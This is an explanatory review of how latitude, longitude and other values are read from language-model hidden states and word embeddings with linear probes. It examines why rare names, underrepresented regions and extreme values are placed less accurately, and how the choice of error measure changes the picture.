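# Where world maps recovered from text lose accuracy: rare names, underrepresented regions and extreme values

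## How a map is recovered from text and how its errors are measured

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word by training only on a very large body of text. Researchers can use a simple formula to convert the numbers a model computes while processing the name of a city into a latitude and longitude that usually fall in the right part of the world. Doing this for tens of thousands of places produces a recognisable world map. Similar formulas give the years in which historical figures died, or the populations of cities.

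The map's errors are uneven. They are probably largest for names that rarely appear in print, regions that English-language writers seldom mention, and values at the extremes of a scale. How large the errors appear depends much on how researchers construct the map and which error measure they use.

### From nearby words to a list of numbers

The Swedish city of Malmö faces Copenhagen across a strait, and people often write about the bridge between the two. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) offers this bridge as an example of how ordinary sentences carry location. Other sentences mention Malmö alongside the name of its municipality, Swedish institutions or prices in kronor. Without giving coordinates, these words together narrow down where the city can be, because different words appear around Lima or Lagos.

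Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how similar each of nearly 16,000 common words was to 33,500 place names, then correlated those similarities with the places' latitude and longitude. British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising* tended to be more similar to the names of places farther east, the names of American universities to those farther west, and *mozambican* and *dengue* to those farther south. The strongest correlations reached 0.45.

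A static word embedding condenses this evidence into one fixed list of numbers per word, often 300 of them. The raw material is a table of how often each pair of words appears close together. Raw counts favour common words, so the usual entry is a comparison with chance:

log( P(i,j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

Each entry in the table is the logarithm of P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)), where P(i,j) is the probability that words i and j share a short stretch of text, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word alone. If *Malmö* and *Copenhagen* appear together ten times as often as chance predicts, their entry is log 10, about 2.3. A pair that appears together exactly as often as chance predicts gets 0. Methods such as word2vec in effect keep the strongest patterns in this table and discard the rest, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry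 of model representations*.

Their work also gives a reason why such a simple formula can recover coordinates. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the chance of two place names appearing together depends only on the distance between the places, and the places are evenly spaced, then the patterns in the table are waves. The longest waves record rough position, and each shorter one adds detail. A weighted sum of these waves can approximate latitude, and linear regression can find the weights. When they tried this on the names of years, adding shorter waves sharpened the predicted date. In the cases they solve in full, the shorter waves are also fainter, so the embedding records rough position more strongly than exact position.

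They also deleted every sentence that named two months of the year. The month embeddings still formed a circle, because many other words vary with the season. By the same logic, Malmö's position on the map need not depend on a few sentences about a bridge.

A static embedding has one list of numbers per spelling, so the list for *Kobe* mixes the Japanese port with the basketball player Kobe Bryant. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, or successive stages of processing, it computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which takes into account the text that came before. In Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, a hidden state holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. Most place names span several tokens, so the layers also have to combine these tokens before a hidden state can represent the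 place.

### Early maps from newspapers and embeddings

The first of these maps did not use a neural network. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took 50 large US cities and samples from three newspapers of the mid-1990s. They expected Memphis to appear with Nashville more often than with Chicago, which is farther away. They computed how similar the contexts of each pair of cities were, then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar pairs lie close together. One axis correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. When students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their averaged positions correlated with the true ones at about 0.8. Multidimensional scaling also does not determine which way is north, so the map may come out upside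 down.

Cities that were rarely mentioned were placed less accurately. The correlation between recovered and actual positions, taking both axes together, was 0.20 to 0.49 for the cities with the fewest mentions and 0.41 to 0.66 for those with the most, though the second group had only five to seven cities per newspaper.

Later studies used some true coordinates to fit the map and tested it on the rest. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted a regression from word2vec embeddings to recorded facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities. For places not used in the fitting, distances between predicted positions correlated with real distances at 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. Some of the mistakes look cultural. The regression placed Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles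 and Mauritius lie, and shifted Central American countries towards South America.

In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) fitted their map on 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. The best embedding placed cities an average of 1,437 km from their true locations, compared with roughly 10,000 km for random placement. They found no clear relation between how often Wikipedia mentions a city and how badly the map places it. This is weak evidence that rare names are placed as well as common ones, because they had kept only cities whose names were among Wikipedia's 10,000 most common words. When they checked the extreme errors by hand, the main cause was that the city shared its name with someone or something more famous, as Kobe and Bismarck do.

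Liétard and colleagues tested neural language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities and fitted the map again, which showed how large the error is when names and locations are unrelated. A linear formula on word2vec embeddings cut the control's error by half. The same approach cut it by 56 per cent on the larger version of BERT, but by only 36 per cent on GPT-2. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 km, accurate enough to identify a city's continent but little more. Overall, the newer models did no better than word2vec, although larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones. The largest model tested had about 345 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest Llama-2 has about 200 times as many.

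### The standard procedure

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) set out the procedure that much later work copies. It starts with a list of entities, meaning named things whose true location or date is on record. For their world map, they used 39,585 towns, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They made separate lists for the United States, New York City, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines.

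Each name then goes through the model, alone or after a short prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark save the hidden state from every layer at the name's last token, when the model has processed the whole name. The hidden states from one layer form a table A, with a row for each place and a column for each number in the hidden state. A second table, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes.

The next step is to fit a probe, a simple model that predicts Y from A. They use ridge regression, which looks for the table of weights W that makes this sum as small as possible:

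‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term adds up the squared misses. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. With thousands of columns, a fit without a penalty would pick up accidents of the particular places on the list. The penalty has a side effect, a slight pull of the predictions towards the average. An exact solution exists, so nobody has to search for it:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

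I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by testing candidate values using only the training places.

Finally, the probe is fitted to the coordinates of 80 per cent of the places and scored only on the other 20 per cent. Related items, such as all songs by one artist, stay on the same side of the split so that the probe cannot date a song from the identity of its artist.

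On the world list, the probes reached an R² (the share of the variation in true positions that the predictions account for) of 0.881 for the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 0.896 for the 13-billion model and 0.911 for the 70-billion model. The same method did far worse on New York City. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised R² on the world list by only 0.015 to 0.02.

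A probe could draw a good map even if hidden states recorded only which country a place belongs to, because it could learn each country's average position from the training places. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from training and had the probe place that country's towns and lakes. Errors more than doubled but stayed far below those of random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some geography beyond country membership, though Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence and do not rule out a hierarchy of simpler region labels.

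For rare names, the entity list matters as much as the formula. Gurnee and Tegmark removed every place whose English Wikipedia page had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020, or between four and five a day. They used page views as a proxy for whether a model could be expected to know a place. This cutoff is sensible for showing that a map exists, but it excludes the rarest names, so the R² of 0.91 describes places that people look up. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that relying on English Wikipedia biases the list towards English-speaking countries. For example, the United Kingdom contributes more railway stations than any other country. Later studies that reuse the list have the same cutoff and the same bias.

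Other filters remove more places. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The author first asked the model which country each of 40,000 places is in, then dropped the roughly 7,000 it got wrong. This filter excludes the places most likely to be badly misplaced, and the average error on the rest was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

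### Reading a value out and asking for it

A more direct method is to ask a model for a city's coordinates. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) gave models three complete sentences with the coordinates of Peoria, Oldham and Plzen, followed by an unfinished sentence for the city being tested. They took the model's continuation as its answer. Their 3,527 cities came from the same database that Liétard and colleagues had used.

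Asking a model for coordinates and probing it can give different results. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, applied both methods to the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, only the versions with extra training to follow instructions gave usable coordinates when asked. The others failed so often that Decoupes and Guille excluded them from the comparison and used a ridge probe to see what geographic information the small models held. Some larger models left out the minus sign on western longitudes, which mirrored towns in Brittany across the Greenwich meridian and put the westernmost towns farthest east. These errors are largely due to notation, but on an error map they would look like ignorance of Brittany.

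Even a probe's results depend somewhat on the wording around the name. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the coordinates before reading the hidden state made almost no difference, whereas Decoupes and Guille got clearly better maps with a question than with the bare name. This may be because they read different layers. Decoupes and Guille read the final layer, where a model computes its next word, and Gurnee and Tegmark took their main results from a layer about 60 per cent of the way through the model.

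Gurnee and Tegmark caution that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, and the model may not use it. A correct answer, meanwhile, may only be memorised. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can describe a spot as a short walk from the beach by repeating a description from its training data. To separate repetition from generalisation, they withheld whole districts of Los Angeles and London from training. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at reproducing descriptions they had seen, but a continuous numerical encoding of location worked better in the withheld districts.

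### Scoring one map

R² compares the misses with the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true latitude or longitude, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect map scores 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. When Barenholtz withheld an entire continent and then predicted the coordinates of its places, every kind of embedding and hidden state in the comparison, including Llama-2's, scored below 0.

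Most of the variation in position on a world map is between countries, so nearly all of a probe's R² comes from getting the country right. Barenholtz tested this on the places from Gurnee and Tegmark's list, using a predictor that is given each place's true country and puts the place at that country's average position. Its R² was 0.96, higher than that of any Llama-2 probe. Within countries, the positions read from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 correlated with the true ones at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. A probe can therefore have an R² of 0.9 and still place towns poorly within the right country.

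Median error is easier to picture than R² because it is a distance, with half the predictions missing by less and half by more. It can also differ between maps with the same R². Barenholtz compared static embeddings made for individual Wikipedia articles, one per place, with the hidden states of Pythia-2.8B, a fairly small open model. Both had an R² of about 0.79, but the median error was 2,448 km for the static embeddings and 1,192 km for Pythia. The median for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 was 758 km. However, the median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. A tenth of the places could move to the wrong continent without changing it. Rare names are a likely place to find such errors, so the mean error is also useful.

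Gurnee and Tegmark add a third measure, proximity error, which is the share of all entities whose predicted positions lie closer to a place's true location than the place's own predicted position does. Zero is best and random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Llama-2, the average was 0.071 with every country in the training data and 0.164 for withheld countries. They argue for the measure on the grounds that a 500 km miss on the East Coast of the United States is much more serious than a 500 km miss in Siberia. That is fair, but it means a thinly documented region can look better by proximity error than by distance. Where the list has few places, few other predictions lie closer to the true location, so even a large miss in kilometres adds little to the proximity error.

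### Comparing two regions

Once each region has an average error, there is still more than one way to state the gap. The numbers below are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in region A (km) | 400 | 100 |
| Error in region B (km) | 900 | 300 |
| Absolute gap (km) | 500 | 200 |
| Ratio, B to A | 2.25 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The larger model reduces the error in both regions and shrinks the absolute gap, the difference between the two errors, by more than half. But the ratio of region B's error to region A's grows, because A's error falls by three quarters and B's by two thirds. The larger model is much better for finding a town in region B, but it can reasonably be said to serve the two regions less equally.

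The Gini coefficient extends the relative comparison to any number of regions. Economists use it for incomes, and Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, applied it to probe errors. For N regions with errors x₁ to x_N it is

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N · Σx)

where the upper sum runs over all pairs i, j and counts each pair in both orders. Equal errors give 0. For the small model the upper sum is 500 + 500 = 1,000 and the lower part is 2 × 2 × 1,300 = 5,200, which gives 0.19. For the large one it is 400 divided by 1,600, or 0.25. The formula that Godey and colleagues print lacks the 2 in the denominator. Taken literally, that doubles every value but leaves the order of the models unchanged.

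They also computed the Gini coefficient from squared errors, averaged by country or by continent. Squaring exaggerates the differences between errors. In the invented example, it would raise the two coefficients from 0.19 and 0.25 to 0.34 and 0.40 without changing where the probe puts any place. Gini coefficients computed from squared errors are therefore not comparable with those computed from errors in kilometres.

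## Why rare names and extreme values should be recovered less well

A recovered map would be more accurate in some places than others even if writers covered every region equally, because positions are estimated from limited evidence. Names with few mentions get noisy estimates, and the best linear prediction from noisy evidence lies closer to the average than the true value does.

### Few mentions, noisy estimates

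Each mention of a town puts a few more words next to its name, and only some of them give any clue to where the town is. If the mentions are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance of the error by n. The typical size of the error is measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so it falls only with the square root of n. Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* traces this rule to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1730 and gives five examples of the harm done by ignorance of it.

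Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, worked out the uncertainty for GloVe, a widely used static embedding. GloVe looks for the list of numbers that best reproduces the logarithm of how often a word appears near each other word. If the other words' numbers stay fixed, this is a weighted regression, and the usual formula gives the variance of the list wᵢ for word i:

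Var(wᵢ) = σᵢ² ( Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ )⁻¹

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times words i and j appear together, vⱼ is the list for the neighbouring word j, and σᵢ² measures the error of the fit. The weight f rises with the count up to 100 and then stays level. Each new neighbour adds a term to the sum, and a larger sum means a smaller variance. In American English text from 1900 to 1999, the variance fell smoothly as words became more frequent. The positions of *rigs* and *illumination* were less certain than those of *she* and *large*.

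The fall may not follow 1/n exactly, because the weight levels off and twenty mentions in one article probably help less than twenty in separate articles. The formula also doesn't cover the rarest names, because it requires a word to have more distinct neighbours than the embedding has numbers (300 here). For facts in language models, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, report something closer to a threshold, reached when a fact's two terms appear together roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times.

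An invented example shows how much the number of mentions can matter. Suppose that the latitudes of towns have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, and that a single mention indicates a town's latitude with a random error of 60 degrees. After n mentions the evidence points to t + e. Here t is the town's true distance from the average latitude, with variance 900, and e is the remaining error, with variance 3,600/n. The best guess is some fraction k of t + e, and its average squared error is

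(1 − k)² · 900 + k² · 3,600/n

The first term is the cost of moving towns towards the average, and the second is the noise that gets through. Their sum is smallest when

k = 900 / (900 + 3,600/n) = n / (n + 4)

This is the same as adding four imaginary mentions of an average town, which pull the estimate towards the mean (shrinkage). With one real mention, the best estimate keeps a fifth of the town's distance from the mean. It keeps half at 4 mentions, 90 per cent at 36 and 99 per cent at 400.

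### One probe for every name

A predictor needs a measure of how reliable the evidence for each name is to shrink that name's estimate by the right amount. An ordinary probe uses one set of weights for all names, so if the evidence takes the simple form t + e, the probe has to apply the same k to a town with 4 mentions as to one with 400.

Suppose half the towns have 4 mentions and half have 400. The average noise variance is then 454.5, and the best single k is 900/1,354.5, or about 0.66. The table compares the probe that uses this k with a predictor that shrinks the estimate for each name according to that name's reliability. Scatter is the standard deviation of the predictions for towns at the same true latitude.

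| | Own reliability, 4 mentions | Own reliability, 400 mentions | One probe, 4 mentions | One probe, 400 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean kept | 50% | 99% | 66% | 66% |
| Scatter (degrees) | 15.0 | 3.0 | 19.9 | 2.0 |
| Typical total error (degrees) | 21.2 | 3.0 | 22.3 | 10.3 |

The single probe increases the error only slightly for rare names but more than triples it for common ones, because it gives less weight to good evidence as well as bad. Both groups move inwards by the same proportion, but the rare names scatter ten times as widely. If real probes behave like this one, rare towns should be misplaced in every direction rather than clustered near the middle of the map.

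Real embeddings may avoid this limitation. A linear probe's prediction moves away from a fixed baseline in proportion to the size of the numbers in the embedding. If rare names have smaller numbers, the same weights place them closer to the baseline. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) summarises earlier work that found a correlation between the overall size of a static embedding and word frequency. A single probe could therefore shrink its predictions partly according to each name's reliability, and the errors for rare names could combine scatter with a stronger pull towards the baseline.

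### Why extreme values move inwards

Shrinkage affects extreme values even when every name is equally common. Let ŷ be the best linear prediction of a true value y. The misses, y − ŷ, cannot be correlated with ŷ. If they were, stretching or squeezing all the predictions would reduce the squared error, and ŷ would not be the best prediction after all. It follows that the covariance of ŷ and y, which measures how far they vary together, equals the variance of ŷ. The slope of the predictions on the true values is then

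Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

The error is ŷ − y, so its slope on the true value is R² − 1. This slope is negative for any imperfect predictor, so high values are predicted too low and low values too high. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, give a version of this derivation and argue that researchers often overlook the result, for instance when estimating brain age. At an R² of 0.9, a place 50 degrees from the mean is placed on average 5 degrees too close to it. At an R² of 0.5, it is placed on average 25 degrees too close.

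This pull toward the mean can make it look as if the training text covers a region poorly. Suppose a list's average latitude is 30 degrees north and R² for latitude is 0.9. Wellington, at 41 degrees south, should appear about 7 degrees, or 790 km, too far north. London, at 51.5 degrees north, should appear about 2 degrees, or 240 km, too far south. The probe would place New Zealand less accurately than Britain even if the training text described both equally well. A list with many places in Europe and North America has its mean near them, so some of the error in Oceania or southern Africa may come from distance to the mean rather than thin coverage.

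When a probe predicts the logarithm of a quantity, the pull toward the average shrinks ratios. With an R² of 0.8, a city with 100 times the typical population would appear to have about 40 times the typical population.

Extreme positions have another disadvantage, even without noise. Karkada and colleagues computed the embedding of an idealised square grid of places, in which the chance of two names appearing together depends only on the distance between the places. The embedding reproduced the centre of the grid accurately but distorted the edges, probably because a place at the edge has neighbours on only one side.

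### Calibrated shrinkage or real bias

An inward pull alone does not show that anything is wrong with a predictor, since the best possible linear predictor has one too. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, offer a check that separates the two cases. They reversed the regression and predicted the true values from the forecasts:

y = α + βŷ + residual

If the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, the slope β is 1, and no rescaling would make the forecasts more accurate. On a map, the towns a probe places at 60 degrees north would then lie at 60 degrees north on average, but towns that truly lie at 60 degrees north would still appear too far south. Both can be true because the towns are grouped by predicted latitude in the first case and by true latitude in the second.

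A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too spread out. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) interprets the slope the same way for medical risks. Mincer and Zarnowitz found a slope of 0.605 for one set of business forecasts of spending on plant and equipment. When the forecast was $10 billion above its average, spending was typically only about $6 billion above its own average.

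They also split the mean squared error into three parts:

(average error)² + (1 − β)² Var(ŷ) + (1 − r²) Var(y)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and true values. For the latitudes of one region's towns, the first part would measure a shift of the whole region, the second a stretch or squeeze, and the third scatter. Such a shift would count as real bias for that region, even if the slope for the whole world were 1.

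Researchers would also need to run the check separately for rare and common names. In the example with 4 and 400 mentions, the slope is exactly 1 for all towns together, but 1.49 for the half with common names and 0.75 for the half with rare names. The predictions are therefore too close to the mean for common names and too far from it for rare ones, which the pooled check doesn't show.

Environmental scientists have disagreed about which variable to regress on the other. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008), in *How to evaluate models*, recommended regressing true values on predictions, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did. Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, objected, using a poorly calibrated model of the river Zwalm in Belgium that underestimated peak flows and tended to overestimate low ones. Regressing the model's output on the measured flows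 showed these errors clearly, while the reverse regression gave a nearly perfect line.

Their objection is valid for anyone who uses the predictions, since a reader who looks up Wellington finds it in the wrong place whatever the value of β. But the two slopes multiply to r², so they cannot both be 1 unless the predictions lie exactly on a line. Lee and Chen propose forcing the slope of the predictions on the true values to 1. In their linear fit, this stretches the predictions away from the mean by a factor of 1/R². The stretching removes the pull toward the mean but amplifies the noise, and the mean squared error rises from (1 − R²) to (1/R² − 1) times the variance of y. At an R² of 0.5, the squared error doubles and the map is no more accurate than guessing the average everywhere.

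Calibrated shrinkage still distorts comparisons between groups. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) models wealth estimates from satellite images as k times the true value plus a constant, with k at most 1. The estimated difference in average wealth between two groups is then k times the true difference. By the same reasoning, two regions at opposite ends of a recovered map would appear too close together.

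### Shared spellings and crowded names

Some errors arise because places share a name. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) argues that a static embedding of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of embeddings for its separate meanings, such as *tie* the piece of clothing and *tie* the drawn match. A linear probe would then return the same weighted mixture of positions. With equal weights, it would place *Birmingham* in the Atlantic Ocean, at about 43 degrees north and 44 degrees west, midway between the coordinates of the cities in England and Alabama. If the weights follow how often each meaning occurs, it would place a small town that shares its name with a famous city very close to that city.

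The month of May has the same problem, since *may* is also a common verb. Karkada and colleagues found its static embedding out of place among the months. In a language model, the bare word stayed out of place in every layer, but the distortion faded when the prompt first indicated that a month would follow. Probes that use a town's bare name lack this kind of context.

Rare names also tend to be split into pieces before a language model processes them. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* that BERT's vocabulary contains *London* and *Paris* but not *Ouagadougou*, the capital of Burkina Faso. For cities outside the vocabulary, they average the embeddings of the pieces, which may also occur in unrelated words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) found in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*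 that, among cities with more than 100,000 people, 46 of 67 in the United Kingdom have their own entry in BERT's vocabulary, compared with 2 of 92 in Nigeria.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how word frequency changes the layout of BERT's hidden states. For each of 500 words, they took ten sentences containing the word and found the smallest ball that contained its ten hidden states. The ball's radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.63, so rare words tended to occupy smaller regions. The names of countries in Africa, Central America and the Caribbean had radii about 15 per cent smaller than those of North American countries. Putting every name into identical sentences narrowed the difference only to 13 per cent.

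The hidden states for less frequent names were also closer to one another. On average, the hidden states for *Canada* had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of 6 other countries, compared with 31 for *Kenya*, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. A version of BERT trained with additional Wikipedia text in 104 other languages showed much the same pattern. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* that the frequency of a country's name in training text is highly correlated with its GDP, so this pattern mainly affects poorer countries.

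Crowding should make a map worse, because a probe has to magnify small differences between names and magnifies the noise with them. The evidence for this is indirect. Cosine similarity reflects everything in a hidden state, so the hidden states for two countries can be similar overall while differing in the few directions that indicate location. Zhou and colleagues also found that rare words were easier to tell apart. A simple classifier misidentified 3 per cent of words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, against 40 per cent of those with more than 10 million. BERT can evidently keep a rare name distinct, but that is weak evidence that it has the location right.

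Counting alone can make rare names look alike. Karkada and colleagues fill their table using a slightly modified version of the logarithm formula, which gives −2, the lowest possible value, to any pair of words that never appears together. They count 16 words on each side of a name, so ten mentions of a town supply at most 320 different neighbours. In a table of 25,000 words, at least 98 per cent of the entries for that town would be −2, as they would for any other town with ten mentions, wherever it was. Many of those entries would be −2 only because the text is too short, not because the words are unrelated to the place.

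### Why a rare town might still be easy to place

A result from Karkada and colleagues supports the opposite expectation. In their table of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, they set every entry for a pair of different months to 0, the chance level. This removed any direct evidence that March is closer to April than to September, yet embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still arranged the months in a circle in the right order.

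They repeated this with a much smaller table of only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with no direct links between months. The months still came out in the right order, but not when the seasonal words were replaced with the numbers from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season. With more seasonal words, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Randomly chosen words also helped, but less.

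The seasonal words help because the time of year is a hidden variable that affects both them and the months. If the season affects N words, it leaves a consistent pattern across N × N entries of the table, and the pattern gets stronger as N grows. The months account for only 144 entries. Karkada and colleagues prove that the effect of erasing a fixed number of entries shrinks to zero as N grows. This depends on the embedding being small enough that it keeps only the strongest patterns and discards most of the damage. An embedding with as many numbers as there are words could reproduce the erased entries exactly.

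Location is also a hidden variable. A village in southern Sweden may never appear in the same sentence as Malmö, but its few mentions might include some of the same regional words, such as *Swedish* and *kronor*. Those words occur in many other sentences, so their embeddings are precise. In the strongest patterns, a word's coordinate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the words it appears with, so a single sentence can supply several clues.

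This can greatly reduce the noise in each mention, though the 1/n rule still applies. If the noise in the invented example fell from 60 degrees per mention to 15, the best estimate after four mentions would keep 94 per cent of a town's distance from the mean, instead of half.

The experiment does not directly test rare towns. Months are very common words, and each lost only its links to the 11 other months while keeping its links to almost 25,000 other words. For a rare town, nearly all the entries are unreliable, even though none may be missing. The table also leaves out rare towns, because it covers only the 25,000 most common words. The geographical examples are the 48 contiguous US states, whose names are all common.

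The helpful words must also be common themselves. For a village in northern Ghana, they might be *cedi*, the national currency, and *harmattan*, a dry wind from the Sahara. English text uses both far less often than *Swedish* or *Baltic*. If only the number of mentions mattered, the Ghanaian and Swedish villages would have similar errors when their names were equally rare. If regional vocabulary also matters, the Swedish village should be easier to place. Even then, words such as *Swedish* and *kronor* would identify the country much more precisely than the village's position within it.

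## Coordinates and dates read from hidden states: errors by region, obscurity and detail

If thin coverage makes towns harder to place, a recovered map should be less accurate in some regions than in others. Godey and colleagues looked for this pattern in eleven families of language models, including GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and Llama-2. They took 39,504 place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list, put each into the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted ridge probes to the hidden states, as Gurnee and Tegmark had.

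Even very small models produced a recognisable world map, and R² rose consistently with model size. The larger version of BERT, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size. The multilingual models did somewhat worse than others of their size.

Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more numbers to predict from. To test whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues attached a copy of each hidden state to itself, and the results got slightly worse. This is a weak control because the copies add no information. In ridge regression, duplicating every column has the same effect as halving the penalty λ. In a better control, Barenholtz cut the hidden states of Pythia-2.8B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to 300 numbers, the length of a typical static embedding, and R² for places fell by at most 0.02.

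### Errors by continent and country

Godey and colleagues averaged the Pythia models' squared errors by continent. The error fell on every continent as the models grew, but the gap between continents did not shrink significantly. The Gini coefficient rose with model size across both countries and continents, so the larger models' errors were less evenly distributed relative to their average. The factor of 2 missing from the printed formula does not affect this comparison.

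Some of the rise across countries could be noise. About 7,900 test places cover more than 200 countries and territories, so many countries have only a few. One large error, such as confusing a town with a famous city of the same name, can dominate such a country's average squared error, and it stands out more when the model is accurate elsewhere. This problem affects the coefficient across continents less.

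A map of errors for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model shows the largest ones in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors are smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America and larger in the Southern Hemisphere.

Godey and colleagues also correlated the error for each place with several possible causes. Southern places had larger errors, though this correlation slowly weakened as the models grew. That is compatible with a rising Gini coefficient, since errors can become more unequal while depending less on latitude. Longitude correlated only mildly with error.

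Coverage was measured by counting country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, Pythia's training text, which gave 15 million matches. The count excluded the names of the places themselves, because a search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, also finds every use of the English word *fully*. Places in frequently named countries had smaller errors, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not statistically significant.

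The population of a place did not correlate with its error. The number of times a country's name appears does correlate with the country's population, at 0.52, and Godey and colleagues conclude that demography shapes the training text but not the models' maps. The contrast is less striking because the first result uses the population of each place and the second uses that of a whole country. A small village in India, for example, is in one of the most populous countries in the world. The list also leaves out places that few people look up, so its small towns are probably known for something and may be as easy to place as large towns that are less notable.

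### Region or edge of the map

Oceania and most of South America lie far south of most places on the list, so the pull towards the mean would give them larger errors even with equal coverage. The table gives rough estimates of this effect, based on an average position of 30 degrees north and 15 degrees east, estimated from the number of places on each continent, and an R² of 0.75 for both coordinates, close to the values for Pythia-2.8B. With these values, the predictions fall, on average, a quarter of the way from the true position to the mean.

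| | Pull in latitude (degrees) | Pull in longitude (degrees) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 5 | 4 | 43 |
| Nairobi | 8 | 5 | 91 |
| Delhi | 0 | 16 | 242 |
| Buenos Aires | 16 | 18 | 598 |
| Chicago | 3 | 26 | 667 |
| Sydney | 16 | 34 | 1,415 |

If position alone determined the errors, they would be very large around Sydney, similar to each other around Buenos Aires and Chicago, and fairly small around Delhi. Errors in Oceania are very large, as this predicts. Most places there are probably in Australia and New Zealand, which English-language writers cover well, so thin coverage is not an obvious explanation for the errors.

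Distance from the middle of the map does not explain the results for South Asia or North America. South Asia is among the worst regions even though Delhi lies almost exactly at the average latitude, while North America does well despite being about 100 degrees of longitude from the middle. South Asia is therefore the clearest case of a regional gap on this map. The gap also appears without any probe in *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle coordinates, where accuracy at associating places with coordinates was 14.7 per cent for North America and 2.6 per cent for South Asia.

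The cause of South America's errors is harder to judge. The comparison with Chicago suggests that position is not the only reason for them, but the pull in the table is an average over all places at a given latitude or longitude, and it can be weaker or stronger in a particular region. Africa's position may even reduce its errors. A probe that always predicted the average position would miss Nairobi by about a quarter as many degrees as Sydney, so a moderate error in Africa could hide how little the model has learned about where places there are.

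Godey and colleagues do not separate the two explanations, but doing so would not be difficult. One could subtract the expected pull toward the mean from each error before averaging by region. One could also refit the probe on equal numbers of places from each continent. This moves the mean without changing the model, so any error that changes as a result comes from the probe. Neighbouring regions with unequal coverage would also make a good comparison. Papua New Guinea and the northern tip of Australia have nearly the same coordinates, so a large difference between their errors could not come from their position near the edge of the map.

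### The seam at 180 degrees

Longitude can also cause errors near the 180th meridian, where its value jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. Suva, the capital of Fiji, is at 178 degrees east, and Apia, the capital of Samoa, is at 172 degrees west. The cities are about 1,150 km apart, but their longitudes differ by 350 degrees. Writers probably use many of the same words about both. A probe that could not tell them apart would do best to predict the average of their longitudes, about 3 degrees east, which is 175 degrees from either city.

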